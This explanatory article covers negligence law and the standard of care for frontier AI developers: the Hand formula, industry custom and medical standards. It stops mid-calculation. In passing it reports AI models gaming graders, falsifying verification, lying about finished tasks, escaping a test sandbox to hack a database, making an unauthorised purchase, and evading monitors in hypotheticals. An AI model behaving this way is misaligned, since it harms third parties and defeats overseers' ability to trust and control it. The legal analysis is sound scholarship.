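# The legal standard of care for aligning frontier AI systems

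## Negligence, reasonable care and what alignment practice involves

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when one has a duty to take it. It is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them for compensation. Judges in England and the United States made most of that law case by case, and it applies to new technologies without a new statute. It therefore already covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Part of their work is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and stay within the limits they set. When that work fails and someone is hurt, a court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care over it. The standard of care is the level of care the law requires, and conduct that falls below it is a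 breach.

Courts have had few chances to say what standard of care applies to frontier AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. Two years later, Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* listed a first batch of suits, mostly over chatbots. The operative rules still come from older disputes about barges, trucks and roadside parking.

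### The elements, and who decides them

The California Supreme Court's *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001) lists what a plaintiff must usually prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. Most lawyers divide causation into two parts. Factual cause means the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Legal cause, which American lawyers usually call proximate cause, excludes harms too remote or unforeseeable to hold the defendant liable for. The plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects factual cause to be harder to prove where a developer argues that extra safety measures would not have prevented the injury. A plaintiff who proves that a company did too little testing would also have to prove that proper testing would have prevented the injury.

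A negligence claim requires a kind of harm the law compensates, such as bodily injury or property damage. Financial loss alone usually does not qualify. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the consumer has no negligence claim because the developer owed no duty of care to prevent purely financial loss.

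In American trials, the judge decides duty, and the jury decides breach and normally causation. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a California freeway to eat a snack, in an area where a sign allowed only emergency parking. A pickup left the road at high speed and hit the trailer, killing the pickup's driver. The jury assigned 10 percent of the fault to the truck driver. An intermediate court overturned the verdict on the ground that the trucking company owed no duty, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a judge ruling on duty must consider a whole category of conduct, here stopping beside freeways. The jury had to decide whether this driver, 16 feet from the nearest lane, had been careful enough. A judge may decide that question only when no reasonable jury could differ on the answer.

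For AI, the duty question would be whether companies that train and run general-purpose models owe a duty of care to the people those models may physically injure. A judge would very probably say yes. A jury would then decide whether a particular company had tested a particular model enough. The division between judge and jury is not always this clear. In *UDR Texas Properties, L.P. v. Alan Petrie* (2017), Justice Don Willett complained that Texas judges ruling on duty in cases about crime on rented property had to weigh the risk against the burden of preventing it, which is very nearly what juries do when they decide breach. The division matters less in England, where a judge sitting alone hears almost every negligence claim.

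### Reasonable care

The test is objective. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the classic account in *The Common Law* (1881), part of which appears in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*. Holmes imagined a defendant who testifies that he thought hard about what a prudent man would do and then did it. Even if the jurors believe him, they must decide whether they themselves think the conduct was prudent. The law makes no allowance for a man born hasty and awkward, because his accidents harm his neighbors just as much. By the same reasoning, a developer's sincere belief that its safety work was good enough does not establish that the work met the standard of care.

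Reasonable care does, however, require people with special skill to use it. Dale Cavallino had driven semi-trailer trucks for 31 years when his truck collided with a car in Wisconsin. The trial judge told the jury to compare him with a reasonable semi truck driver who had the learning and experience of people with a commercial license. Cavallino objected that this raised the standard of care. In *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino* (2015), Justice Shirley Abrahamson held for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that it did not. The standard is still ordinary care, but special knowledge is one of the circumstances in which a person acts, and a reasonable person who has it uses it. People in a trade must also show at least the knowledge and skill of a reasonable member of that trade.

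Choi applies the objective test to people who build AI models. All of them, including hobbyists, would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows, and ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse. They would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. That exception probably protects a frontier developer less than it seems to, because the developer's own staff may have done the research, and under the Wisconsin rule a defendant has to use what it actually knows.

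Holmes expected the vague test of reasonable care to give way over time to definite rules about specific precautions. He also saw that this would not happen in cases that recur too rarely for judges to learn from them, which judges are glad to leave entirely to the jury. For now, alignment failures do not recur often enough for judges to develop such rules.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbor with five other barges tied up outside it. Two men from a tug reset its lines, the tier broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left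 21 hours before the accident and had no good excuse. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless and so should bear part of its own loss.

Judge Learned Hand reduced the matter to three quantities. P is the probability that the barge will break away, L is the size of the injury if she does, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. Care is lacking when

B < P × L.

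Hand put no figures into the formula. He considered the short winter days, the wartime traffic and the barges that tugs were constantly moving, and held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

The burden of a precaution includes more than money. Hand recognized that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". With AI, the burden includes the useful work that a precaution prevents the model from doing for people. Ramakrishnan considers this a main reason to prefer negligence over stricter rules, because a court can weigh public benefits that never appear in the developer's revenue. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, lists the same three factors of likelihood, severity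 and burden. Willett quotes it and regards the balancing as mainstream.

Suppose a developer is about to let a model work as an agent on its customers' computers. In this invented example, there is a 2 percent chance that within a year the model breaks into an outside company's systems and wipes its data, causing $50 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million. A monitoring system that halts suspicious actions would cost $400,000 and cut the chance to 0.5 percent, reducing the expected loss by 0.015 × $50 million = $750,000. That is more than the system costs, so going without it is careless. A second layer of monitoring would cost another $600,000 and cut the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. This would reduce the expected loss by only 0.004 × $50 million = $200,000, so reasonable care does not require it.

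The comparison has to be made separately for each precaution, because few precautions remove a risk entirely. This test also leaves some victims without a remedy. If the developer installs the first monitor and the break-in happens anyway, on these numbers nobody was negligent and the injured company bears its own loss. Under strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, the developer would be liable.

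### What a developer does to align a model

Programmers wrote traditional software line by line, but a modern AI model consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, that start out more or less random. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. Engineers cannot tell how the model will behave by reading its weights, so they have to shape and check its behavior in other ways. Ramakrishnan describes this process in some detail, and at each stage the developer makes choices that a court could examine.

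To align a model, developers have to write down how it should behave. Anthropic publishes a document, which it calls a constitution, that states its intentions for its Claude models. Developers also write system prompts, which are standing instructions for a model in a particular setting, such as a chat window or a coding tool. A plaintiff's lawyer might first ask whether any of these documents addressed the conduct that caused the harm.

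The developer then trains the model toward the written intentions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers supplied by people or other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model trained on human judgments scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the scores. Newer methods reward answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and coding. Any of these rewards can reinforce behavior the developer did not intend. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that automated graders can lead models to exploit flaws in the grading and that human feedback can reward flattery and manipulation. Choosing training tasks is therefore also a safety decision. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it did not use the extremely long or real-world-facing tasks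 that could plausibly give a model an incentive to seek power.

Testing covers both what the model can do and what it tends to do. For example, a developer worried that its chatbot might encourage suicide can measure how often it does so and retrain it. But the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities may become clear only after release, and researchers still disagree about what to conclude from staged experiments in which models have used blackmail.

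The harm a misaligned model can do depends on what it can access. Developers now give models web browsers, computer terminals and payment details. OpenAI's Operator agent once spent $31 on eggs with its user's credit card, though no instruction justified the purchase. In a much more serious incident that came to light in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. A jury hearing a claim over a similar incident would want to know who set up the containment and how they checked it.

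Monitoring depends on how the developer makes the model available. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for bad behavior, correct it and cut off access. It can do none of this once it posts the weights for anyone to download. Intermediate options include giving the model first to a few trusted users. Before any release, the company must also decide whether to use the model internally. Frontier developers already use their strongest models for AI research, and negligence law applies to a careless internal deployment that injures an outsider just as it does to a careless release.

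Nobody knows a method that guarantees alignment. Developers answering METR's questionnaire reported models that had circumvented constraints, falsified verification and lied to users about finishing a task. A harmful failure can therefore happen even when the developer was careful, so the plaintiff ordinarily has to show what the developer should have done differently.

### Misalignment and misuse

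A claim about alignment alleges that the system acted against its developer's intentions, while a claim about misuse alleges that a person used it to do harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of each. In the misalignment example, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer wanted. In the misuse example, a criminal uses a model to build a computer worm that the criminal could not have built alone, and the complaint is that the developer released the model without decent safeguards. In a third example, researchers ask a model for a worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's defenses. This example shows that a developer can be careless even when the model does what it was told.

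Misuse claims face an early obstacle because a wrongdoer, not the developer, directly harms the victim. Courts ask whether the developer could have foreseen the crime, and American states have long disagreed about how far gun manufacturers should be liable for shootings. An alignment claim may involve no such wrongdoer, though a developer could try to argue that the model itself was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation. Choi finds this argument unpersuasive, because a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls likely remains responsible if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the precise manner was not. Some cases involve both misuse and a failure of training, such as jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into dropping its safeguards.

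With no wrongdoer to blame, much of the weight in an alignment case falls on breach.

### When experts disagree about the precaution

Suppose the developer in the invented example did not use the $400,000 monitor, the break-in happened, and two experts testify. One says the monitor would have cut the yearly risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, a benefit of $750,000. The other says a capable model would have evaded it nearly every time, leaving the risk at 1.8 percent, a benefit of $100,000. The experts agree about the cost and the damage, but the developer was careless by the first expert's estimate and sensible by the second's. Forgoing the monitor was careless if it would have removed at least 0.8 percentage points of risk, and there may be no measurement good enough to tell whether it would have.

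Juries often choose between experts. Three testified in the Wisconsin truck case, and the defendant's witness thought that driving as slowly as the official standards required could itself be dangerous. But the jury could rely on a retired driving instructor's testimony that all the literature called for cutting speed by a third on wet pavement. Choi thinks that reasonableness works less well as a standard where opinion is deeply split, and notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledged in its AI risk management framework a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure that risk. Choi also sees some grounds for hope, since commercial developers use much the same techniques and may yet agree on how to use them safely. Until they do, a jury may hear from competent people who looked at the same evidence and would have made opposite choices, and it may have no clear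 basis for calling either choice unreasonable.

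## How courts use industry custom

A jury that cannot choose between two experts can look at what other companies do. In negligence law, custom means what people in a trade usually do about a given risk. Courts accept custom as evidence of reasonable care but do not treat it as conclusive, whether the company followed it or departed from it. Medicine is the main exception, because accepted practice in the profession generally sets the standard of care.

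Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, compliance with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find that it was. New Jersey's model jury instruction, *Civil Model Jury Charge 510h Standards* (2017), allows jurors to find a defendant negligent even if it followed its industry's standard, provided they think the industry's practices fall short of reasonable care. New Mexico's jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, describes compliance with custom as evidence of ordinary care that is "not conclusive". In Missouri, a court may disregard a custom even when nobody has challenged the evidence of it, according to vLex's guide for trial lawyers, *Section 12.4 Industry Custom* (2017).

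### The tugs without working radios

The leading case on custom arose from the loss of two coal barges in a storm. On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on their route, around midnight on March 8. By noon the next day they were in an easterly gale near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, its pumps failed, and it sank on March 10, after the tugs had rescued the crews.

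Four other tugs had left the Virginia Capes that same afternoon with three loaded barges each, and all four had put into the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had picked up weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day, and the one for the evening of March 8 predicted fresh to strong winds. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but these were the captains' own sets, one of them (on the *Montrose*) homemade, and neither worked properly.

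In *The T.J. Hooper*, the owners of the barges and the coal blamed the tugs. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), found nothing wrong with the captains' seamanship, so the case depended on whether the tug owner should have provided working radios. No statute required them, since the radio law covered only steamers carrying fifty or more people, so Coxe looked at industry practice. One captain had testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs carried sets, and Coxe concluded that the use of radio was close to universal. He held that the owner had a duty to supply effective sets. The captains' testimony established factual cause. One admitted that he would "certainly" have gone into the breakwater had he heard the radio reports, and the other that he quite likely would have.

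The Second Circuit upheld the result in 1932, in an opinion by Learned Hand (Go Syfert, *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*). Hand found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios. Only one towing company did so, and the rest relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. Coxe had looked at the same evidence, but he counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever owned it, while Hand counted owners who supplied one. Whether a custom existed depended on how the judge described the practice, and the same difficulty would arise with AI. Every frontier developer might monitor its agents, while only one uses a monitor that can halt an action before it happens.

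Hand then rejected the defense that the trade had not generally adopted radios. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Tugs pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile could not maneuver well, and their crews had no other way to learn of distant weather. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent practice, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He concluded that courts ultimately decide what care is required, and that some precautions are so necessary that a defendant cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else omitted them too.

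Hand did not need to go that far. He saw no custom either way, because some tug owners and captains had radios and some did not. In such a case, he wrote, a court could at least say that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". Later judges still adopted his broader remark about a lagging trade, and applied it well beyond the case's formal subject, which was seaworthiness, a ship's fitness for its voyage. Go Syfert counts 381 citations of the decision across 89 courts, including a federal court in Wisconsin in 2023.

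In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite the case to support their claim that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law. They describe going without a radio as the common practice of the time, but neither judge found that it was. Their conclusion is also too strong. Hand's reasoning lets a court demand more than a trade usually does, but it does not make voluntary standards binding. A plaintiff could offer them as evidence of what reasonable care involves, and the jury would decide how much weight, if any, to give them.

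### What a party has to prove

In July 1976, Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bathtub in his rented New York apartment when the sliding glass door shattered and cut him severely. The door was ordinary glass, which looks the same as tempered safety glass. A jury assessed his damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40 percent for his own carelessness. An intermediate court dismissed the claim, reasoning that the landlords had no duty to replace the glass unless the tenant or an earlier accident had alerted them to the danger. New York's highest court disagreed, holding in *Trimarco v. Klein* that Trimarco's evidence of custom was enough for a jury to find the landlords negligent (Fuchsberg, 1982).

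An expert testified that builders had commonly used shatterproof materials for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. Safety organizations and federal agencies had published warnings about plain glass in bathrooms. The most damaging evidence came from the landlords' own managing agent, who agreed that since at least 1965, landlords installing shower glass had customarily chosen safety glass or plastic.

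Fuchsberg explained that a custom need not be universal, but it must be fairly well defined and exist in the defendant's own line of business, so that a court can reasonably assume the defendant knew of it or was negligent not to know. It must also bear on the danger that caused the injury. Fuchsberg began from older cases in which a customary way of working had removed "certain dangers", and shatterproof glass removes the danger that hurt Trimarco. A custom among landlords of putting rubber mats in bathtubs would not have helped him. Similarly, even if all AI developers screened users' requests for help with weapons, that would be weak evidence that one of them should have watched its agent for destructive actions.

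A party that relies on a custom has to prove it. Alexi's *evidence of general practice in tort law*, which covers Canadian law, quotes a 1991 Supreme Court of Canada judgment under which courts will assume a custom without proof "only in the rarest and most patently obvious cases". This requirement could be a serious obstacle for someone suing an AI developer. The plaintiff can demand the defendant's records, but a custom consists mostly of what the defendant's competitors do, and Kierans and colleagues describe frontier developers' safety practices as highly opaque.

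The exact content of the custom matters too. The managing agent had admitted only that landlords used safety glass when they installed new glass, not that they replaced old doors like Trimarco's. Fuchsberg left this to the jury, which could decide that a door that was once reasonably safe had become unsafe because of the modest cost of safety glass and its growing use. A developer that keeps an old model in service after its competitors have added a safeguard to theirs could face a similar argument.

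The trial judge had also told the jurors that one landlord's better practice does not establish a standard. That instruction can be reconciled with Hand's willingness to side with the few who thought radios necessary. Although a single careful company does not make a custom, its experience can still persuade a jury that a precaution works and is worth its cost, and on Hand's approach that may be all the plaintiff needs.

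Trimarco lost his verdict when Fuchsberg ordered a new trial on liability. The trial judge had let the jury hear about a statute requiring safety glass in new installations from July 1973. The statute did not cover Trimarco's older door, and Fuchsberg held that admitting it had prejudiced the landlords.

### Why departing from custom hurts more than complying helps

Under the formal rule, following an industry custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. In practice, proving a departure has usually helped plaintiffs more than proving compliance has helped defendants.

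A defendant who followed industry custom has shown only that it behaved "in an ordinary way", in the words of a comment to section 13 that H2O quotes. The jury must still decide whether the ordinary way was careful. A plaintiff who proves that the defendant departed from custom has proved much of what is needed to show breach, because the custom supplies the precaution that the defendant should have taken. Fuchsberg adds that a custom reflects the judgment and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical in actual operation, and gives others the chance to learn of the safe way. The defendant will have trouble arguing that the burden (B in the Hand formula) is prohibitive when its competitors routinely bear it. It will also have trouble claiming that it had never heard of the risk.

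Such a plaintiff must still prove that the departure from custom was a proximate cause of the accident, as Fuchsberg required, because the custom does not show that the precaution would have prevented this particular injury. A defendant can also answer that it used a different method that was at least as good, but it then has to defend that method to a jury, after an accident, when every competitor uses the customary one.

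### Arguments for and against deferring to custom

A drawback of Hand's approach is that judges and juries may overrule people who know far more than they do. A jury sees one accident in hindsight, while a trade has dealt with the same risk many times and has paid both for precautions and for at least some of the accidents that happened without them. A practice that lasts for decades under these conditions may contain practical knowledge that no expert witness could fully explain. Deference to custom would also let companies know in advance what the law requires.

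That argument works best when the people at risk are customers, who can refuse to deal with a careless company or insist on paying less. Strangers can do neither. Bederman, a law professor who wrote about custom in many fields of law, observes that the parties to a tort usually share no community, and that custom often meets with skepticism in tort law for that reason. In the invented example of the agent that wipes an outside company's data, the first monitor is worth its cost, but the developer's customers would not pay extra for it because all of the benefit goes to outsiders. Every other developer is in the same position, so without liability the whole industry could leave the monitor out, and a court that deferred to that custom would be approving a careless practice. Customers may also be unable to protect themselves if the developer knows much more about the risk than they do.

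Unlike most accident victims, the barge owner in the tug case had a towing contract with the tug owner and could have bargained for working radios. The argument for deferring to industry custom was therefore stronger than usual, but Hand still refused to defer.

Older customs can also reflect more knowledge. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, argue that custom is valuable largely because it reflects what a trade has learned together over time, and that customs surrounding a technology as new as AI reflect very little such learning. They attribute the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand, whose opinion does not contain it, but their argument does not depend on the attribution. Their account of medical X-rays suggests another reason for caution, since a jury may find it hard to tell whether a practice spread because it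 keeps patients safe or because it looks good in court. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated the technique in 1895, and many doctors were wary of it. American courts started to admit X-ray images as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon reading advice to take them in difficult cases, if only for their own protection.

Giving weight to custom can also discourage safer methods. Suppose that the customary way of training an agent leaves a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 million accident, and that a new method would reduce the chance to 0.6 percent. Suppose also that juries find the developer negligent after 20 percent of accidents when it followed custom and after 60 percent when it did not. All these figures are invented. The developer's expected liability is

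0.01 × $50 million × 0.2 = $100,000 with the customary method, and

0.006 × $50 million × 0.6 = $180,000 with the new one.

The new method prevents two accidents in every five and costs the developer $80,000 a year more in expected liability. The developer may try to prove in court that its method was safer on average, but a new method has a short record, so the developer will have little evidence. Hurwitz and Lu make the related point that formal standards can coordinate competitors and hinder the adoption of rival technologies.

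Both worries apply to alignment. Methods change quickly and the customary one may not be very good, which is a reason not to protect developers merely for following it. Courts should also be slow, for that reason, to penalize a developer for trying something else. The present rule allows both results, but it makes it hard to predict which one a jury will choose.

### Written standards in technology cases

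A written industry standard differs from a custom, since a standards body can publish a document that few companies follow. Companies may also all follow a practice that nobody has written down. But courts treat written standards and custom in much the same way, and far more technology cases involve written standards.

Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 of these cases. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability", together with words for negligence or defective design. They read the results and kept decisions that discussed in substance how a standard affected the outcome. The sample contains only reported decisions, many of them about defective products rather than negligence. Hurwitz and Lu warn that it is not comprehensive, is too small for econometric analysis, and mixes states with different laws. They offer it as a guide to the questions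 that come up, not as a measure of how often courts answer them a particular way.

They also disclose that an AI model did part of the work. Hurwitz and a research assistant summarized the cases, and Hurwitz outlined the two parts of the article that report the survey and apply it to AI. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then looked for further patterns and wrote the first draft of both parts, which Hurwitz revised. The prompts included checks for invented material, but at least one error got through. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which combines the names of two cases that the article cites correctly elsewhere. The general findings fit the older case law and are believable, but a lawyer should read any case before relying on the article's description of it.

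Complying with an industry standard almost never settles whether a defendant is liable, and failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Compliance seems to help defendants most with punitive damages, the extra sums that juries award to punish. Courts have generally refused these damages where the defendant met the relevant standards. Pennsylvania courts do not let a manufacturer tell the jury that it complied with industry standards when the plaintiff brings a strict liability claim for defective design.

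Courts consider where a standard came from. A federal court in Georgia trusted standards from the International Organization for Standardization partly because of how that body develops them. In a Wisconsin case, evidence about a standards committee's membership raised doubts about whether it represented a broad cross-section of the field. Standards that a legislature or agency has adopted can do more than serve as evidence, since a statute may create a presumption in favor of companies that comply. A company's own policies are also evidence, though courts have not treated them as binding.

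A standard also has to apply to the defendant. Federal workplace safety rules are addressed to employers, so some judges have excluded them from suits against machine manufacturers. An Ohio court excluded an engineering standard on the use of hammers because jurors might have thought it legally bound the injured user. For AI, Hurwitz and Lu expect arguments over whether a document was meant for the company that trained a model, the business that deployed it or the person who used it.

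*Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida over a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, shows that what an industry standard covers can matter a great deal. Tesla wanted to show the jury SAE J3016, a Society of Automotive Engineers document that sorts driving automation into levels, as evidence that its system was "level 2" and needed a driver's constant supervision. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the document as unfairly prejudicial, but the judge disagreed and let Tesla use it. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

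The verdict does not show how the jurors weighed J3016, but the document might not have helped Tesla much. It classifies systems by how the driving is divided between car and driver. This could support Tesla's claim that the driver was supposed to supervise the car, but it could not establish that Tesla had taken reasonable care to make sure drivers did so, or that its marketing had not encouraged them to relax. An AI developer that showed it had put its model in the right risk category would have the same problem if the complaint was about what the developer did afterwards.

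Timing also complicates the use of custom, because companies often adopt a standard after the accident in question. In a Mississippi case, a court held that a 1975 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. But a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard for the narrower purpose of showing that a safer design had been feasible when the manufacturer built the machine. Both situations are likely to recur with AI, since developers keep changing their models and safeguards after release. If every frontier developer were using a particular monitor by 2028, that might help prove that a developer could have built one in 2026, but it would not prove that going without one in 2026 departed from custom.

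## Why medical law lets the profession set the standard

Courts have long given doctors the deference that Learned Hand refused to give tug owners. Under the professional standard, a doctor who follows the customary practice of competent peers has taken reasonable care, and a jury cannot find otherwise because it thinks the whole profession is too lax. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) cites recent decisions that still describe the law this way, including one from Nebraska's highest court in 2018. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

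Under the traditional standard, custom also counts against a doctor who departs from it. *Medical Malpractice* (Karlson and Erwin, 1979) quotes an English treatise of 1823 stating that a surgeon was liable for any deviation from the established mode of practice. American courts soften this with the respectable minority rule, which protects a doctor whose method is accepted by only a minority of respected peers.

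The patient has to prove what the accepted practice was, nearly always through expert witnesses. LSU Law explains that proving the accepted practice usually proves breach as well, unless the parties dispute what the doctor did. For example, if a doctor admits that she never mentioned prenatal testing for a genetic disease, and an expert establishes that doctors in her position offer it, the patient has proved breach.

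Custom is often hard to prove. Experts often don't know what share of their colleagues would have done what the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could settle it. Many patients are also too unusual for any prevailing practice to exist. Peters finds that courts often avoid the problem by letting experts testify that the care was "acceptable" or "appropriate", without saying what other doctors do. Courts that allow this are applying a looser rule than the one they state.

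### Why courts defer to doctors

Judges' main worry has been that lay jurors would decide medical questions. In 1937 Missouri's highest court refused to let jurors call a treatment negligent when the most skillful surgeons uniformly used it. In 1953 a federal appeals court, applying Pennsylvania law, upheld the dismissal of a claim because the experts disagreed about the best treatment, and the court thought a lay jury should not decide a question that divided doctors. On that reasoning, disagreement among experts protects the defendant, whereas in an ordinary negligence case, such as that of the Wisconsin truck driver, the jury chooses which expert to believe.

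Peters thinks the worry about juries is overstated. Researchers have compared malpractice verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers. Patients won about half of the trials that the reviewers thought they should win, between a fifth and a third of the toss-ups, and 10 to 20 percent of the weak cases. Juries did fairly well on the weak cases, since physician reviewers typically disagree with one another 25 to 30 percent of the time. Most of the juries' errors favored doctors. Parties settle many claims before trial, so the cases that juries decide may be unrepresentative. Peters accepts that this could explain some of the results, but thinks the pattern is too consistent across studies for it to explain them all.

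Courts also trusted a licensed profession to put its patients first. Clarence Morris, a law professor, argued in 1942 that doctors were more likely than drovers, railroads and merchants to do their best. The Arizona Supreme Court relied on the same idea in a 1985 case against Volkswagen. It reasoned that doctors could set their own standard, and automotive engineers could not, because doctors did so mainly to protect the public and not to raise profits. To set their own standard, AI developers would have to explain why courts should treat them like doctors rather than automotive engineers.

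Medicine may no longer deserve that trust. Peters cites findings that cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than those who do not, and that physicians who own a laboratory order more laboratory tests. *Customary Corruption* (Satz and Vertinsky, 2025) describes how drug companies influence the education, research and regulation that shape prescribing habits. If a company makes a doubtful use of its drug customary, it also changes the standard by which courts judge doctors who prescribe the drug for that use.

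Another reason for deference is that medical outcomes are uncertain. Patients get worse even under excellent care, and Morris feared that an ordinary test of reasonableness would let a lawyer "make a law suit out of any protracted illness". The doctor could lose their reputation as well as money. This uncertainty is a good reason to require expert evidence, because a bad result proves little by itself. It is a weaker reason to make custom conclusive, because a patient who must produce an expert on what a reasonable doctor would have done already cannot win merely by pointing to the illness.

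Custom can also be wrong for a long time. Cancer surgeons were once so sure of the radical mastectomy that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades, and thousands of women underwent a mutilating operation that Peters calls worthless. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* describes another way custom can go wrong, in which doctors order unneeded tests to stay well clear of liability. If enough doctors do this, the tests become customary, and a doctor who omits them is then in breach.

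### From local to national standards

Courts that judge doctors against their peers must decide which peers to use. From about 1870, American courts applied the locality rule, which compared a doctor with others in the same community. English courts never adopted this rule. In *Tefft v. Wilcox* (1870), the Kansas Supreme Court reasoned that small-town doctors might know the textbooks as well as anyone but saw far fewer operations than city surgeons, so patients could not expect the same skill from them. Karlson and Erwin trace the rule to contract law, on the theory that patients implicitly agreed to the level of skill available where they lived.

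The strict locality rule let a town's only doctor set the standard alone. It also required the patient's expert to be local, and few doctors wanted to testify against a neighbor, so many states began to admit outside experts who knew the local practice, or to compare doctors with those in similar communities. The Washington Supreme Court pointed out in 1967 that these changes produced more witnesses but still allowed a small group of careless doctors to establish a low standard. Courts in many states later abandoned local standards altogether, arguing that uniform medical school curricula and board certification had long since removed the reason for them.

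States adopted national standards in different years, so economists could test whether the change affected treatment. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, Frakes (2013) estimated that adopting a national standard closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a state's rate of using various treatments and the national rate. For example, if 15 percent of births in a state were by cesarean section and the national rate was 25 percent, the state's rate would rise to between 18 and 20 percent.

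The data came from a national survey of about 260,000 hospital stays a year from 1977 to 2005. During that period, fifteen states and the District of Columbia adopted a national standard, and Maryland dropped one. Frakes measured the gap between each state's treatment rates and the national rates, and compared how that gap changed after a new law with how it changed in other states over the same years. Most of the analysis dealt with childbirth and major heart procedures, since hospitals handle nearly all of both.

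Frakes's appendix reports two checks. The first assigned invented law changes to states that had made none and repeated this 5,000 times. Fewer than 1 percent of those runs produced a convergence in cesarean rates as large as the real one. The second looked at admissions for heart attacks, strokes, hip fractures and internal bleeding, where doctors have little discretion. Those rates did not converge significantly, which is what one would expect if the law was affecting doctors' choices.

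Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found the same convergence in surgery rates at county level, with larger effects in rural counties. Some of it could reflect which doctors chose to work in a state, as *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* explores, rather than changes in how individual doctors practiced. Either way, the legal standard seems to have affected surgery rates. A standard based on custom pushes doctors toward the average of whatever group the court compares them with. This doesn't necessarily improve care, since the national surgery rate may itself be too high or too low.

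### The glaucoma case

*Helling v. Carey* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington, is the best-known rejection of medical custom. Barbara Helling, who was nearsighted, first consulted the ophthalmologists Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin in 1959, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she returned repeatedly with irritated eyes, which they attributed to the lenses. Carey did not measure her eye pressure until October 1968, when she was 32. The test indicated glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. By then she had lost essentially all her peripheral vision, and her central vision had shrunk to about 5 degrees by 10. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

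Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, though it did require a test when symptoms suggested glaucoma. Carey testified that glaucoma affected perhaps one in 25,000 people under 40, and 2 to 3 percent of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors, and an intermediate court affirmed.

The state's highest court reversed. Justice Hunter quoted Hand's remarks about a lagging trade and held that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and it required no judgment. Early detection would have allowed treatment to stop the disease. The court ordered a new trial on damages only. This went further than the tug case, because some tug owners and captains already had radios, while nobody had testified that ophthalmologists routinely tested young patients. The judges also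 did not leave the question of negligence to a jury.

Hunter's reasoning about the risk is open to criticism. He wrote that the one young patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. But doctors cannot know in advance who that patient is, so they have to test everyone. Suppose each test costs $10. Finding one case among patients under 40 then costs

25,000 × $10 = $250,000,

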